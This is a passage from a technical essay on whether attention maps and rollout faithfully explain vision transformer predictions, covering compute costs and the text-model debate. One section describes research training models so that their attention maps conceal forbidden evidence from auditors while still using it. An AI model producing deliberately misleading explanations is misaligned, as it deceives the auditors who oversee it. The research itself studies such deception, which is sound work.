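a = softmax(q_CLS Kᵀ/√d)

In ViT-B/16, each head computes the dot products of one query of length 64 with 197 keys. This takes 12,608 multiply-adds per head and about 151,000 across the 12 heads, less than a hundred-thousandth of the forward pass. At 1024 × 1024 pixels, the total rises to 3.1 million, and the resulting rows take up 0.1 MB, compared with 0.4 GB for the full attention matrices. The map is the same as the one eager attention would give, apart from rounding.

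Some models rotate or normalise the queries and keys after the linear maps that produce them, so the program has to save the rotated or normalised versions. To check that it has the right ones, the program can multiply the recomputed weights by the value vectors. The result must match the kernel's output for the class token in each head.

This shortcut doesn't work for rollout, which traces content back through the patch tokens. The earlier three-token example used all three rows of the first layer. Because the softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, every patch token receives some weight in layer 12, so its row in layer 11 contributes to the map. The same applies at each layer down to layer 1, so rollout needs one row from layer 12 and all 4,097 rows from each of the eleven layers below it.

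Recomputing the scores for those eleven layers takes 142 billion multiply-adds at 1024 × 1024 pixels. The forward pass takes about 660 billion.

| Map for ViT-B/16 at 1024 × 1024 pixels | Extra multiply-adds | Share of the forward pass | Memory for attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer, one row recomputed | 3.1 million | 0.0005% | 0.1 MB |
| Rollout from stored tables, class token's row only | 0.18 billion | 0.03% | 0.8 to 4.8 GB |
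| Rollout with the scores recomputed in tiles | 142 billion | 21% | One tile at a time |
| Rollout from stored tables, full matrix products | 756 billion | 115% | 0.8 to 4.8 GB |

The counts leave out averaging the heads. The last row is for the textbook version of rollout, which multiplies complete matrices. Its number of operations grows with the cube of the number of tokens, so it takes 0.5% of a forward pass at 224 pixels but more than a whole forward pass at 1024.

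### Measurements from language models

Language models have the same problem because their inputs are often thousands of tokens long. In *FlashAttention with Statistics*, Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026) tried to detect answers that a supplied text does not support. A small language model reads the text and the answer, and a classifier uses summary statistics of the model's attention to identify unsupported answers. They sorted such statistics into four tiers by how much work each adds to FlashAttention. The last column of the table extends their scheme to images.

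| Tier | Extra work | Example from language models | Counterpart for a ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fused | Running sums inside the kernel | Share of attention on the supplied text | Share of the class token's attention on a region outlined beforehand |
| Lookup | A few scores per row, computed again | Weight on the first token | Last-layer map |
| Rescore | Every score, computed again | Total attention each token receives | Rollout |
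| Dense | The whole matrix, stored | Complete attention maps | Every head's full table |

A last-layer map needs one complete row instead of a few entries from each row, but that is about as many scores as one lookup per row. Rollout belongs with the rescored statistics because each of its steps is a weighted column sum. If rᵢ is the share that has reached token i so far, the next step computes Σ rᵢAᵢⱼ for every token j. Volodichev and colleagues compute column sums with every rᵢ equal to 1. They go through the tiles a second time and use each row's stored L to turn scores into final weights. The same procedure with the rollout shares as rᵢ would produce a rollout map without storing any attention matrix. They did not build this version, which would have to keep the queries and keys of the first eleven layers until the forward pass ended, about 140 MB at 1024 pixels.

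They timed their kernels on an NVIDIA H100 with Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Computing the statistics behind five published detectors, for every head in every layer, made a forward pass take 16% longer at 2,000 tokens and 1.4% longer at 35,000. For the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, the increases were about 170% and 6%.

For comparison, they also computed the statistics from stored weights. On an input of 7,200 tokens, 785 of which belonged to the answer, storing the weights added 501 ms and 2.1 GB of memory to the forward pass, while their kernels added 53 ms and 23 MB. The slower method already limited memory use by storing only the answer's rows, one layer at a time. Keeping every layer's full weights for their longest input of 8,400 tokens would have taken about 160 GB, more than the GPU's 94 GB.

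The advantage disappeared on short inputs. For texts of 90 to 253 tokens, a range that includes the 197 tokens of an ordinary ViT, their kernels added only 5 ms of GPU work, but the forward pass slowed from 33 ms to 108 ms. Nearly all of the increase came from Python code that started thousands of small operations and repeatedly waited for the GPU to finish. In single-layer tests with around 500 tokens, storing the weights was slightly faster for one input at a time (1.19 ms versus 1.26 ms), while their kernels were faster for batches of eight (4.71 ms versus 7.60 ms). Switching to eager attention may therefore be the fastest and simplest solution at 224 × 224 pixels.

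The method carries over to images, because a ViT computes its weights with the same softmax, but the percentages don't. Volodichev and colleagues computed statistics only for the tokens of the answer, a small part of a long input, which helps to explain why the added time fell to 1.4%. A last-layer map would add even less because it needs only one row, but rollout needs every row. Their measurements suggest how long that would take: with heads of length 64, as in ViT-B/16, computing all their statistics, including the column sums, took 2.1 to 2.2 times as long as attention alone. An image also has about twice as many scores as a text with the same number of tokens, because each token in a language model attends only to earlier ones.

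### Models without a usual map

For many newer image models neither switching implementations nor recomputing a row is possible, because there is no class token whose row could serve as the map. Nishankar and colleagues left rollout undefined for five families of models for this reason:

- Swin computes attention inside small windows, which it shifts from layer to layer.
- PVT-v2, a pyramid design, shrinks the set of keys and values before it computes attention, so a column no longer stands for one patch.
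- MaxViT alternates between attention within local blocks and attention across a sparse grid.
- MobileViT combines attention with convolutions, which also move content between positions.
- EfficientViT uses linear attention, which replaces the softmax with a simpler function.

Linear attention never forms a table of weights for all pairs of tokens, even in unfused code, because without the softmax a model can multiply the keys by the values first and then multiply the queries by the result. The Swin and pyramid designs also merge patches between stages, so their attention tables change size and rollout cannot simply multiply them. For a 224-pixel image, the last stage of these models has a 7 × 7 grid, so a map read from that stage would have 49 cells of 32 × 32 pixels, compared with 196 cells for ViT-B/16.

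A plain ViT that averages its patch tokens instead of using a class token is an easier case. Every patch token counts equally towards the prediction, so the natural substitute for the class token's row is the average of all the rows in the last layer. Computing that average also means summing each column, which requires either the stored table or a second pass over all the scores.

Grad-CAM needs no class token, but it is not a reliable replacement in every one of these models. Nishankar and colleagues measured how often a heatmap's brightest pixel fell inside a box around the labelled object. Grad-CAM's brightest pixel fell inside the box on every image with Swin, but on only 55% of images with the larger of two EfficientViT models, compared with 61% for a randomly chosen pixel.

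### When an attention map is nearly free

A last-layer map of a ViT with softmax attention and a class token takes negligible computation at any image size, provided the program recomputes only a single row or already runs on code that stores the weights. For rollout, the image also has to be small. At 224 × 224 pixels, the only noticeable slowdown comes from the slower attention code. At 1024 × 1024, rollout takes up to several gigabytes of memory or about a fifth more arithmetic.

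The time needed also depends on when the map is requested. If a doctor asks for it only after seeing the prediction, the fused kernel has already discarded the attention weights. The program then has to run the whole model again, unless it kept the class token's query and the last layer's keys, which take up 0.3 MB for a small image and 6.3 MB for a large one. With those, it can draw the last-layer map immediately.

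## The view that attention weights are not an explanation

The case against attention as an explanation comes from research on models that classify text. By 2019, researchers had been publishing heatmaps of attention over words for several years, usually assuming that bright words were responsible for the model's output. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this assumption in *Attention is not Explanation* and concluded that it was mostly false. Others disputed their experiments within months. Reviews such as *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still apply the argument to attention maps in transformers, although Jain and Wallace tested models that were not transformers and had a single attention layer.

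Most of those models were BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions. A BiLSTM produces one vector per word, called a hidden state, which also contains information about the surrounding words. The attention layer gave each hidden state one weight, and a classifier received the weighted sum. Jain and Wallace trained such models to classify film reviews, tweets, news articles and hospital discharge summaries, to answer questions about a text, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For comparison, they trained simpler models in which each vector depended only on its own word.

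"Attention is not Explanation" assumes that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and replacing them with very different weights should change the prediction.

### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace compared the attention weights with the gradient of the output with respect to each word's input, and with leave-one-out, the change in the output when one word is deleted. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relation.

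The ranges below cover the different classes in a task.

| Task | Attention and gradient, BiLSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Attention and gradient, simpler model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in discharge summaries | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

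A τ of 0.37 means attention and the gradient order about 68% of word pairs the same way, compared with 50% for a random ranking. For the hockey and baseball posts, agreement was barely better than random.

A long text contains many irrelevant words, whose order among themselves is noise. An attention map could therefore pick out the five words that matter and still get a low τ because it ranked the other 170 differently. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this objection but point out that noise should also have lowered the figures for the simpler models and the agreement between the gradient and leave-one-out, which was on average at least 0.2 higher than attention's agreement with either. They leave open the possibility that attention agrees well with the other measures on the few most important words.

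A second objection is to testing attention weights by comparing them with gradients. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, describe work by Neely and colleagues, who compared several explanation methods on a BiLSTM and a small transformer and concluded that agreement between methods should not count as a test unless the right answer is known. Jain and Wallace did not treat gradients as the right answer, so a low correlation shows only that at least one of the two measures does not track importance, not which one.

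Lopardo and colleagues derived the gradient for a one-layer attention model and found that it contains a token's attention weight as a factor. This explains why attention weights and gradients agree when nothing mixes the words before the attention layer. In a BiLSTM, a high weight on the hidden state at "waste" may reflect information from anywhere in the sentence. Jain and Wallace suspected that this mixing caused the low correlations in BiLSTMs.

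### Removing the highest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the easier question of whether the weights rank the vectors that enter the attention layer, rather than the original words, by importance. They set chosen weights to zero in a trained model, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. The models sorted questions into ten topics or predicted the ratings of reviews. Some attended to every word of a text, while others had a final attention layer over its sentences.

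For recurrent models with attention over sentences, Serrano and Smith compared removing the highest weight with removing a random one. In 8% to 12% of texts, depending on the dataset, only removing the highest weight changed the class. It was much rarer for only the random removal to change it. So the weights contained some information about importance. But in 84% to 90% of texts neither removal changed the class, even though these models usually had ten or fewer sentences to attend to. They suggest that the evidence was often redundant, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences.

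They then removed weights one at a time, starting with the highest ranked, until the class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared the attention ranking with a random one and with a ranking by the gradient of the model's decision with respect to each attention weight. Attention usually needed fewer removals than the random ranking. But in every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention on at least 1.6 times as many texts as it needed more.

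This comparison somewhat favours the gradient, because the gradient with respect to a weight estimates the effect of changing that weight, which is what the test measures. The result still counts against attention, because if removing a smaller set of vectors is enough to change the class, the vectors with the highest weights were not the most important ones. For some models, at least half the texts kept their class until nearly all the weights were removed, so even the better rankings would have made poor explanations.

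Serrano and Smith also varied how much the model mixed words before applying attention. When each word's vector could draw only on its close neighbours, the class changed after far fewer removals than with a recurrent network. With no mixing, it took even fewer removals, and attention ranked the vectors about as well as the gradient or better. These results and those from Jain and Wallace's simpler models suggest that attention weights are a reasonable guide to importance when each vector represents one word, but become less reliable as the vectors mix.

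### Different weights, nearly the same output

The best-known argument in the dispute comes from Jain and Wallace's other experiment. They replaced a trained model's attention weights and left everything else unchanged. With its original weights, the model put much of its attention on "waste" in a negative film review and gave the review a score of 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. They found other weights that concentrated on "was" and gave the same score. They argue that a heatmap of the original weights is misleading, since "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the score.

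To find such weights, they searched for the set that differed most from the original while changing the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and 0.69 for sets that do not overlap. For many texts, they found weights with a divergence close to 0.69. In a simpler test, they shuffled the weights at random 100 times per text, and the output often hardly changed, even when one word had held most of the attention.

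The exception was the diabetes task. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output a great deal, and it was hard to find very different weights that gave the same output. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words in the discharge summary were strong evidence by themselves, so the prediction failed without attention to them. When the model predicted no diabetes, it was easy to replace the weights without changing the output much.

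These results are possible because different attention weights can produce the same output. In the earlier FlashAttention example, three tokens had the values 1, 5 and 10 and the weights 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, which gave an output of 2.79. The weights 0.800, 0.002 and 0.198 also give 2.79. The second token's share falls from about a quarter to almost nothing, but this doesn't affect any later step in the model because the output is the same. Similar vectors make such substitutions easier, and if all the vectors were identical, any weights would give the same average. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) cites work by Mohankumar and colleagues, who found that the hidden states of such recurrent models are very similar. When they trained the states to differ more, removing high-attention words changed the prediction more easily.

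Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but rejected this experiment. A model computes its attention weights with parameters that it learned together with all the others. Jain and Wallace detached the attention weights from those parameters by choosing new ones separately for each text, without showing that any one model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected to requiring that an explanation be the only possible one, and wrote that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation".

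That second reply is weaker than the first if the goal is faithfulness. One prediction can have two true explanations, for instance when either of two words would have been enough to produce it, but a faithful heatmap has to describe what this model did with this text. If the output would have been the same without attention to "waste", the weight on "waste" was not necessary for it. Wiegreffe and Pinter partly concede this, writing that the existence of alternatives does not matter if an explanation only has to be plausible, but that checking for them is a reasonable test of a more demanding kind of explanation.

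### Four tests of whether the weights matter

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, using BiLSTMs and the same classification tasks. In the first, they fixed all attention weights to the same value and retrained the model. If it performed as well as before, the task did not need attention, and replacing the weights could not show anything about attention in general. On the two news tasks, performance fell by less than one percentage point, so they excluded both from the later tests.

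They next retrained the ordinary model with eight different random seeds to measure how much the seed alone changes the attention weights. The weights varied little for short film reviews (SST) but a lot for patients without diabetes, so the very different weights that Jain and Wallace had found there are less surprising. This weakens the evidence from the search, but it does not help anyone who wants to use a heatmap. If two equally good models trained on the same data highlight different words in the same text, the choice of words depends as much on the random seed as on the evidence.

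In the third test, they transferred the weights to a simpler model that processes each word separately. If the BiLSTM's weights were arbitrary, they should have been useless to it. Finally, they trained an adversary, a complete model that had to reproduce the original model's outputs while its attention weights differed as much as possible. Its loss for each text was

difference in output − λ × difference in attention

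where λ sets how much the second goal counts. Unlike the weights that Jain and Wallace found, the adversary's weights come from one set of parameters that works for all texts.

The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and reach 1 for a perfect classifier. The last three columns show the simpler model's scores with weights from three different sources.

| Task | BiLSTM, learned weights | BiLSTM, equal weights | Simpler model, equal weights | Simpler model, BiLSTM's weights | Simpler model, adversary's weights |
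|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | – | – | – |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | – | – | – |

The BiLSTM's weights helped the simpler model on all four tasks, more than the weights that model learned itself. With the adversary's weights, the simpler model did worse on IMDB and SST than it did with equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention weights from ordinary training contain real information about which words matter, and that an adversary cannot easily reproduce it.

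This is good evidence that the weights identify words that are useful for the task. It is weaker evidence that the BiLSTM relied on those words, because the test measures how well a different model performs. The adversary's failure is also ambiguous, because its recurrent network may have moved the useful information into the hidden states of unimportant words before attending to them. Its weights would then correctly indicate where the information was, but a model that processes each word separately would gain nothing from them.

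The adversarial models also gave Jain and Wallace some support. For every task, Wiegreffe and Pinter found one whose F1 score was within 0.01 of the original model's and whose attention differed from the original's by at least 0.4 on the scale that ends at 0.69. The attention weights could not differ as much as when Jain and Wallace chose them separately for each text, but a single model could still have quite different weights and produce nearly the same outputs. Wiegreffe and Pinter write that this should give pause to anyone looking for one faithful interpretation in attention.

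### Training a model to hide what it uses

An adversary that must differ from another model everywhere tends to produce strange heatmaps. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) had the more practical concern that a company might train a model whose attention maps conceal one particular kind of evidence from an auditor. They criticised the replacement experiments of Jain and Wallace and of Serrano and Smith because the models never produced the altered weights, so nobody would have relied on those weights as explanations. They instead trained models to produce misleading weights.

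For each task, they chose a set of forbidden words and added a penalty to the training loss,

−λ log(1 − s)

where s is the share of attention on those words. The penalty is 2.3λ if the forbidden words receive 90% of the attention, and 0.01λ if they receive 1%. Nothing in the loss stops the model from using the words.

One of the models they trained this way was BERT, a text transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads that makes its prediction from a class token, as ViT-B/16 does. The results below are for λ = 0.1, with attention averaged over the heads.

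| Task | Forbidden words | Accuracy with those words removed or masked | Ordinary BERT: accuracy, attention on them | Penalised BERT: accuracy, attention on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician or surgeon | Words showing gender | 95.0% | 97.2%, 13.9% | 97.2%, 0.01% |
| Gender of a biography's subject | Words showing gender | 72.8% | 100%, 80.8% | 99.9%, under 0.001% |
| Sentiment of a film review followed by an unrelated sentence | The whole review | 50.4% | 90.8%, 59.0% | 90.9%, under 0.01% |
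| Admission to graduate school | Applicant's rank and percentile | 68.2% | 74.7%, 2.6% | 76.2%, under 0.1% |

In the third task, the penalised model classified the sentiment of a review correctly 91% of the time, although its attention map showed almost no attention to the review. The only other text was an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, and a model using that sentence alone could only guess. Penalising the highest weight in any head, instead of the average, worked about as well, so inspecting the heads one by one would not have revealed that the model used the review.

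Pruthi and colleagues also showed three graduate students heatmaps from BiLSTMs for the physician or surgeon task. The students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions with ordinary attention and 0% with the penalised model, although that model used gender too. They rated the penalised model's heatmaps 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.00 for ordinary attention and 1.00 for an adversary like Wiegreffe and Pinter's. The deceptive maps were believable because the training removed attention only from the forbidden words and left it on other relevant words, such as "medicine".

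The smaller models got around the penalty in two ways. The BiLSTM moved the information into neighbouring words. When Pruthi and colleagues set the remaining attention on gender words to zero, it still identified gender correctly in over 99% of cases. A model that did not mix information between words had to make the vectors of the forbidden words much longer, so that even a tiny attention weight passed on enough information. Pruthi and colleagues did not trace how BERT got around the penalty, but they had blocked attention between forbidden and permitted words in every layer, which rules out the BiLSTM's method.

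Without knowing how a model was trained, an auditor cannot infer from a dark region on its attention map that the model did not use that region. These models needed a special penalty to produce misleading maps, so none of this means that an ordinary model's map is misleading.

### Why use attention when other methods exist

By 2020, the dispute had led to several attempts to make attention more faithful, and Bastings and Filippova questioned their purpose. They observed that the goal in most of the papers was to find the inputs most relevant to a prediction, for a developer who needed a faithful answer. Saliency methods, such as gradients, the propagation of a score backwards through the network, and occlusion, are designed for that goal. They follow the computation from the input to the chosen output, whereas attention weights describe one point along the way. Bastings and Filippova asked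 why researchers who were checking attention against gradients did not just use the gradients.

They considered compute and dismissed it as a concern, because a backward pass also takes very little and computing the gradient takes one line of code. The times measured for Grad-CAM and rollout support this for ViTs on a large GPU. Their argument is less convincing for a small device that processes a continuous stream of images and may have no software for backward passes.

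They also list problems with their alternative. Occlusion can lower a prediction because the altered input looks unlike anything in the training data, and some saliency methods give unreliable results. They don't recommend a particular method. Their paper shows that there is no special reason to make attention the default explanation, but it contains no experiments, so it cannot establish that gradients are more faithful for a particular model. They criticize only the use of attention as an explanation, and call research into what attention does inside a model perfectly justified.

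### What carries over to vision transformers

The numbers from the text experiments do not apply to vision transformers. Serrano and Smith say that models with several heads, or with self-attention, might behave differently, and Jain and Wallace drew firm conclusions only about recurrent networks. The recurrent network in their models could carry information between words without any attention, which is why equal weights did so little damage. In a ViT, information from a patch can reach the class token only through attention. Bastings and Filippova report a similar contrast between two text tasks. Random attention weights hardly affected text classification, while equal weights substantially damaged machine translation, which relies more on attention.

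The arithmetic of alternative weights does carry over to vision transformers. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved that when the number of tokens exceeds the length of a head's value vectors by at least two, infinitely many sets of weights generally give exactly the same output. ViT-B/16 has 197 tokens and value vectors of length 64. Apart from extreme cases, each row of weights can therefore shift in at least 197 − 64 − 1 = 132 independent directions without changing the prediction. The example with the values 1, 5 and 10 had 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 such direction.

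Brunner and colleagues measured how much of BERT's attention has no effect by subtracting the part that cancels out when multiplied by the value vectors. The raw and corrected weights were identical for texts under 64 tokens and differed more as texts got longer. In the middle layers, the correction removed a large peak of attention on the token that separates sentences. A heatmap of the raw weights would have shown that token as important.

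Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, found a gap in this proof that resembles Wiegreffe and Pinter's first objection. Brunner and colleagues had looked for any weights that give the same output, but a head can only produce weights that come from its queries and keys, which are short vectors. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that attention weights are closer to unique than the proof suggests, but still not reliably unique.

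In the last layer of a ViT, if the keys and values stay fixed, the class token's attention weights can change only through its query. The query has 64 entries per head, and keeping the head's output the same imposes 64 conditions, which normally leaves no room for gradual change. But the prediction depends on much less than the full output of every head. In a model that only distinguishes benign from malignant, a single number has to stay the same, while the 12 heads have 768 query entries between them. Very different attention maps could therefore still, in principle, give the same prediction. Finding out how different they can be in a trained ViT, and whether training would ever lead to them, requires experiments.

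Mixing is also a problem in ViTs, and it may be worse there because the last layer follows eleven others rather than one recurrent network. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much of each token in BERT still came from the word at its own position. The median was 31% after the first layer and 11% after the last. In the last two layers, another word was the largest contributor for 30% of tokens. These figures are for text, but they show how far a last-layer map can be from a map of the input. Rollout addresses this problem by tracing the mixing through the ViT's attention weights, which a BiLSTM's recurrent mixing doesn't have.

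A further experiment suggests that even complete knowledge of the attention weights might leave much of a model's decision unexplained. In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) replaced every attention table in BERT and two similar models with a constant average over many texts, then trained a small classifier on the frozen model's vectors. Performance fell by only 8% on average across six language tasks. An attention map from such a model would look the same for every text of a given length, so it could not explain why the model classified one review as positive and another as negative.

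Ordinary transformers adapt their attention to the input, and Hassid and colleagues found that better models lost more performance when their attention was held constant. Constant attention tables also suit text better than images, since many heads in text models mostly attend to the same or a neighbouring word, while an object can appear anywhere in a photograph. The classifier in that study also used the vectors of all tokens in all layers, not just the final class token. The 8% therefore can't be used to predict how much ViTs would lose. But in ViTs too, the value vectors and MLP outputs depend on the image, and attention maps don't show them.

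Jain and Wallace's own exceptions contradict the claim that attention is never an explanation, and so does the good performance of attention in models without mixing. But training a ViT to choose the right class does not require its attention weights to match the evidence it uses. Pruthi and colleagues' BERT, which has the same number of layers and heads as ViT-B/16 and also classifies from a class token, shows that the weights can fail almost completely to match the evidence without any loss of accuracy. An attention map alone is therefore not evidence of what a prediction depended on, however sensible it looks.

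Someone has to test, for each model, whether its attention maps agree with how its output changes when the image changes. If removal tests on a few hundred scans showed good agreement, a hospital could reasonably use the maps, which take little compute, on similar scans. A new scanner or a retrained model would require new tests.

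## The view that attention is a real, if partial, record of the decision

In a ViT, information from the image patches can reach the class token only through attention. Defenders of attention maps argue that the weights are therefore part of the calculation that produced the predicted class, and that a map of them records something the model did. LIME and RISE, by contrast, infer what mattered from the model's outputs alone.

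People have read attention maps as at least a partial record of the model's decision since the first ViT. According to *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023), a survey, Dosovitskiy and colleagues used rollout to show that their model attended to the parts of the image relevant to its class. *Inhibited Self-Attention* (2026) uses attention maps to criticise ordinary ViTs. It presents a photograph of a cat that these models classified correctly without attending to the cat, and concludes that they frequently rely on the background. That conclusion holds only if the map shows the evidence the model used, since otherwise the model may have relied on the cat itself.

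Defenders of attention maps usually claim only that attention is part of the explanation. Ayyar and colleagues argue that attention is still a valuable signal after filtering, and Wiegreffe and Pinter had already called it one explanation among several.

### What the routing argument proves

In a ViT that classifies from a class token, a patch can affect the prediction only if other tokens attend to it. If attention to the patch's token were blocked in every head of every layer, nothing in the patch could change the prediction. In practice, this requirement never rules out a patch, because the softmax gives every token at least a tiny weight.

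The guarantee also applies only to all the layers together, so the argument is a better defence of rollout, which follows every route to the class token, than of a last-layer map.

It does not follow that a patch with a lot of attention has a lot of influence. For each token i, a head adds αᵢvᵢ to its output for the class token. If the vector g describes how the class score responds to small changes in that output, the token's direct effect on the score is roughly

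αᵢ(g · vᵢ)

and the attention map shows only αᵢ. In a photograph of a bird, a patch of sky might have a weight of 0.30 and a g · v of 0.1, which adds 0.03 to the score. A patch of beak with a weight of 0.05 and a g · v of 2 would add 0.10, although it is six times darker on the map. For the map to rank patches correctly, the content of the patches must not upset the order that the weights give them. In short, routing has to track influence. The architecture does not ensure this, so defenders need evidence from trained models.

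### Object outlines without labels

The DINO maps did more than any argument to persuade people that attention in ViTs is meaningful. Caron and colleagues trained one network on small and large crops of a photograph to match the output of a second network that saw only large crops. The second network's weights were a running average of the first's, and neither network received labels. To measure how well the resulting attention outlined objects, they kept the patches with the most attention, which together held 60% of the class token's last-layer attention. They compared this mask with hand-drawn ones using Jaccard similarity, the area the two masks share divided by the total area they cover.

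| Model | Random baseline | Trained with labels | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, 16-pixel patches | 22.0% | 27.3% | 45.9% |
| ViT-S, 8-pixel patches | 21.8% | 23.7% | 44.7% |

The DINO maps clearly contain information about objects. Different heads also highlighted different objects or parts, including small ones such as a flag, so the attention weights are not arbitrary.

But comparing a map with a human outline tests only whether the map looks plausible to people. Caron and colleagues did not hide the highlighted patches to see whether the network's output changed. In their comparison, the ViT-S trained with labels classified 79.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 77.0% for a linear classifier on DINO's features, yet its maps matched the outlines barely better than the random baseline. Either it used the objects and its last-layer attention failed to show this, or it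 relied heavily on other parts of the pictures. Overlap with an outline cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

*Teaching Matters* (2022) repeated the measurement at every layer and for several training methods. Supervised ViTs had much worse maps than self-supervised ones in the later layers, but the gap was smaller in the early and middle layers. A supervised ViT may therefore locate the object early and later collect information about it from other tokens. If so, a poor last-layer map would be weak evidence about whether the model used the object.

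More recent work has mostly tried to sharpen the outlines. *ViTAMINS* (2026) presents maps from a newer self-supervised method that capture details such as a bear's claws. *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2026) describes earlier analyses as often qualitative, examines all the heads systematically and keeps only those that mark objects. This is sensible for finding objects but could do harm when explaining a classifier, because the discarded heads may have carried evidence from the background.

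### Giving one model's attention to another

Li, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*, tested whether attention patterns are useful to a model. Their teacher was a ViT-L, with 24 layers of 16 heads each, trained to reconstruct hidden patches of images. The student had the same architecture but started from random weights and was trained to classify ImageNet photographs.

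In the version called Attention Copy, the teacher processes every image alongside the student and supplies all 384 of its attention tables. The student learns everything else, including its value maps and MLPs. In Attention Distillation, an extra term in the training loss penalises differences between the student's attention and the teacher's. The student computes its own attention, so it can work without the teacher after training.

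| How the student was trained | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| From scratch, no teacher | 83.0% |
| Attention Copy | 85.1% |
| Attention Distillation | 85.7% |
| All the teacher's weights, then fine-tuned | 85.7% |
| Attention Copy from an untrained teacher | 72.7% |
| Attention Copy, tables averaged over heads | 82.2% |
| Attention Copy, tables averaged over images | 79.7% |

Pretraining improved performance by 2.7 percentage points, and copying only the pretrained teacher's attention gave 2.1 points of that gain. A student that copied an untrained teacher did far worse than one with no teacher, so the benefit came from what the teacher had learned. Li and colleagues conclude that attention patterns cause most of the improvement from pretraining. This is strong evidence that attention matters to a ViT.

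The last row of the table supports both sides of the dispute. Using the same attention tables for every image lowered the student's accuracy by 5.4 points, so attention has to adapt to the picture. But the student still classified about four out of five photographs correctly, much as BERT had kept most of its performance with constant attention. Much of the information that distinguished the classes must therefore have come from the values and the MLPs.

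Attention Copy also shows why a heatmap may not explain a particular prediction. The teacher and student have identical attention tables for any photograph, so their last-layer maps and rollouts are identical too. But the teacher had learned to use those tables to reconstruct missing patches, while the student uses them to name an object. The map cannot show which of the transmitted information the student's answer depended on. Li and colleagues also found that the internal vectors of such students differed from those of the fine-tuned teacher about as much as the vectors of a model trained from scratch did.

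The usual heatmaps also lose some of what made the attention useful. They average over the heads, and when Li and colleagues averaged the teacher's attention this way before the student copied it, accuracy fell below that of a student without a teacher. The student that reached 85.7% had learned to match only the first 18 of the teacher's 24 layers. In the example they show, its attention in layer 24 resembled that of a model trained from scratch. The 85.7% result therefore doesn't support last-layer maps.

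*Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 pretrained teachers from 11 ViT families, with shorter training. Attention from seven families helped the student, but attention from the other four, which included CLIP and DINO's successor DINOv2, left it up to 5.1 points worse than a student without a teacher.

The cause was that DINOv2 has LayerScale and the standard student does not. LayerScale is a set of learned multipliers that scale what each attention or MLP step adds to a token. Copying attention from a small DINOv2 model lowered the standard student's accuracy by 3.2 points. When the student also had LayerScale, starting from random values, the same teacher's attention raised its accuracy by 13.7 points over the same student without a teacher. The effect of attention on a model therefore depends on components that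 attention maps do not show.

Qin and colleagues also measured how well each teacher's last-layer map located the labelled object by drawing boxes around the bright regions and comparing them with boxes drawn by people.

| Teacher | Location score | Effect of its attention on the standard student |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 79.9% | Helped |
| DINOv2 | 69.8% | Harmed |
| CLIP | 68.9% | Harmed |
| DeiT, trained with labels | 51.6% | Helped |

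The ordinary supervised classifier had the worst maps of the four, but its attention was useful to another model. Attention can evidently be useful even when its map looks unconvincing. This supports the claim that attention matters, but it also weakens the case for judging attention by eye.

### The native-readout hypothesis

The most direct evidence for the view comes from removal tests on semiconductor wafers. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, propose the native-readout hypothesis, which holds that an explanation's faithfulness under a given test is limited by how close it is to the model's own decision mechanism. Rollout is close to that mechanism because it uses the attention tables that carried information to the class token. Grad-CAM is further away because it reconstructs importance from gradients. They do not use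 "native" to mean exact, since rollout averages the model's heads and multiplies its layers' tables together, which the model never does when it classifies an image.

They trained four kinds of models to sort wafer maps into nine classes, eight of which are defect patterns. A wafer map is a 64 × 64 pixel image in which each pixel marks the background, a working chip or a defective one. The ViT was ViT-Tiny, with 12 layers and 3 attention heads per layer, and it used 4 × 4 pixel patches. For the deletion score, they set pixels to zero, the background value. The first column of scores below averages three training runs with 198 images each, and the others come from one run per model. Lower scores are better.

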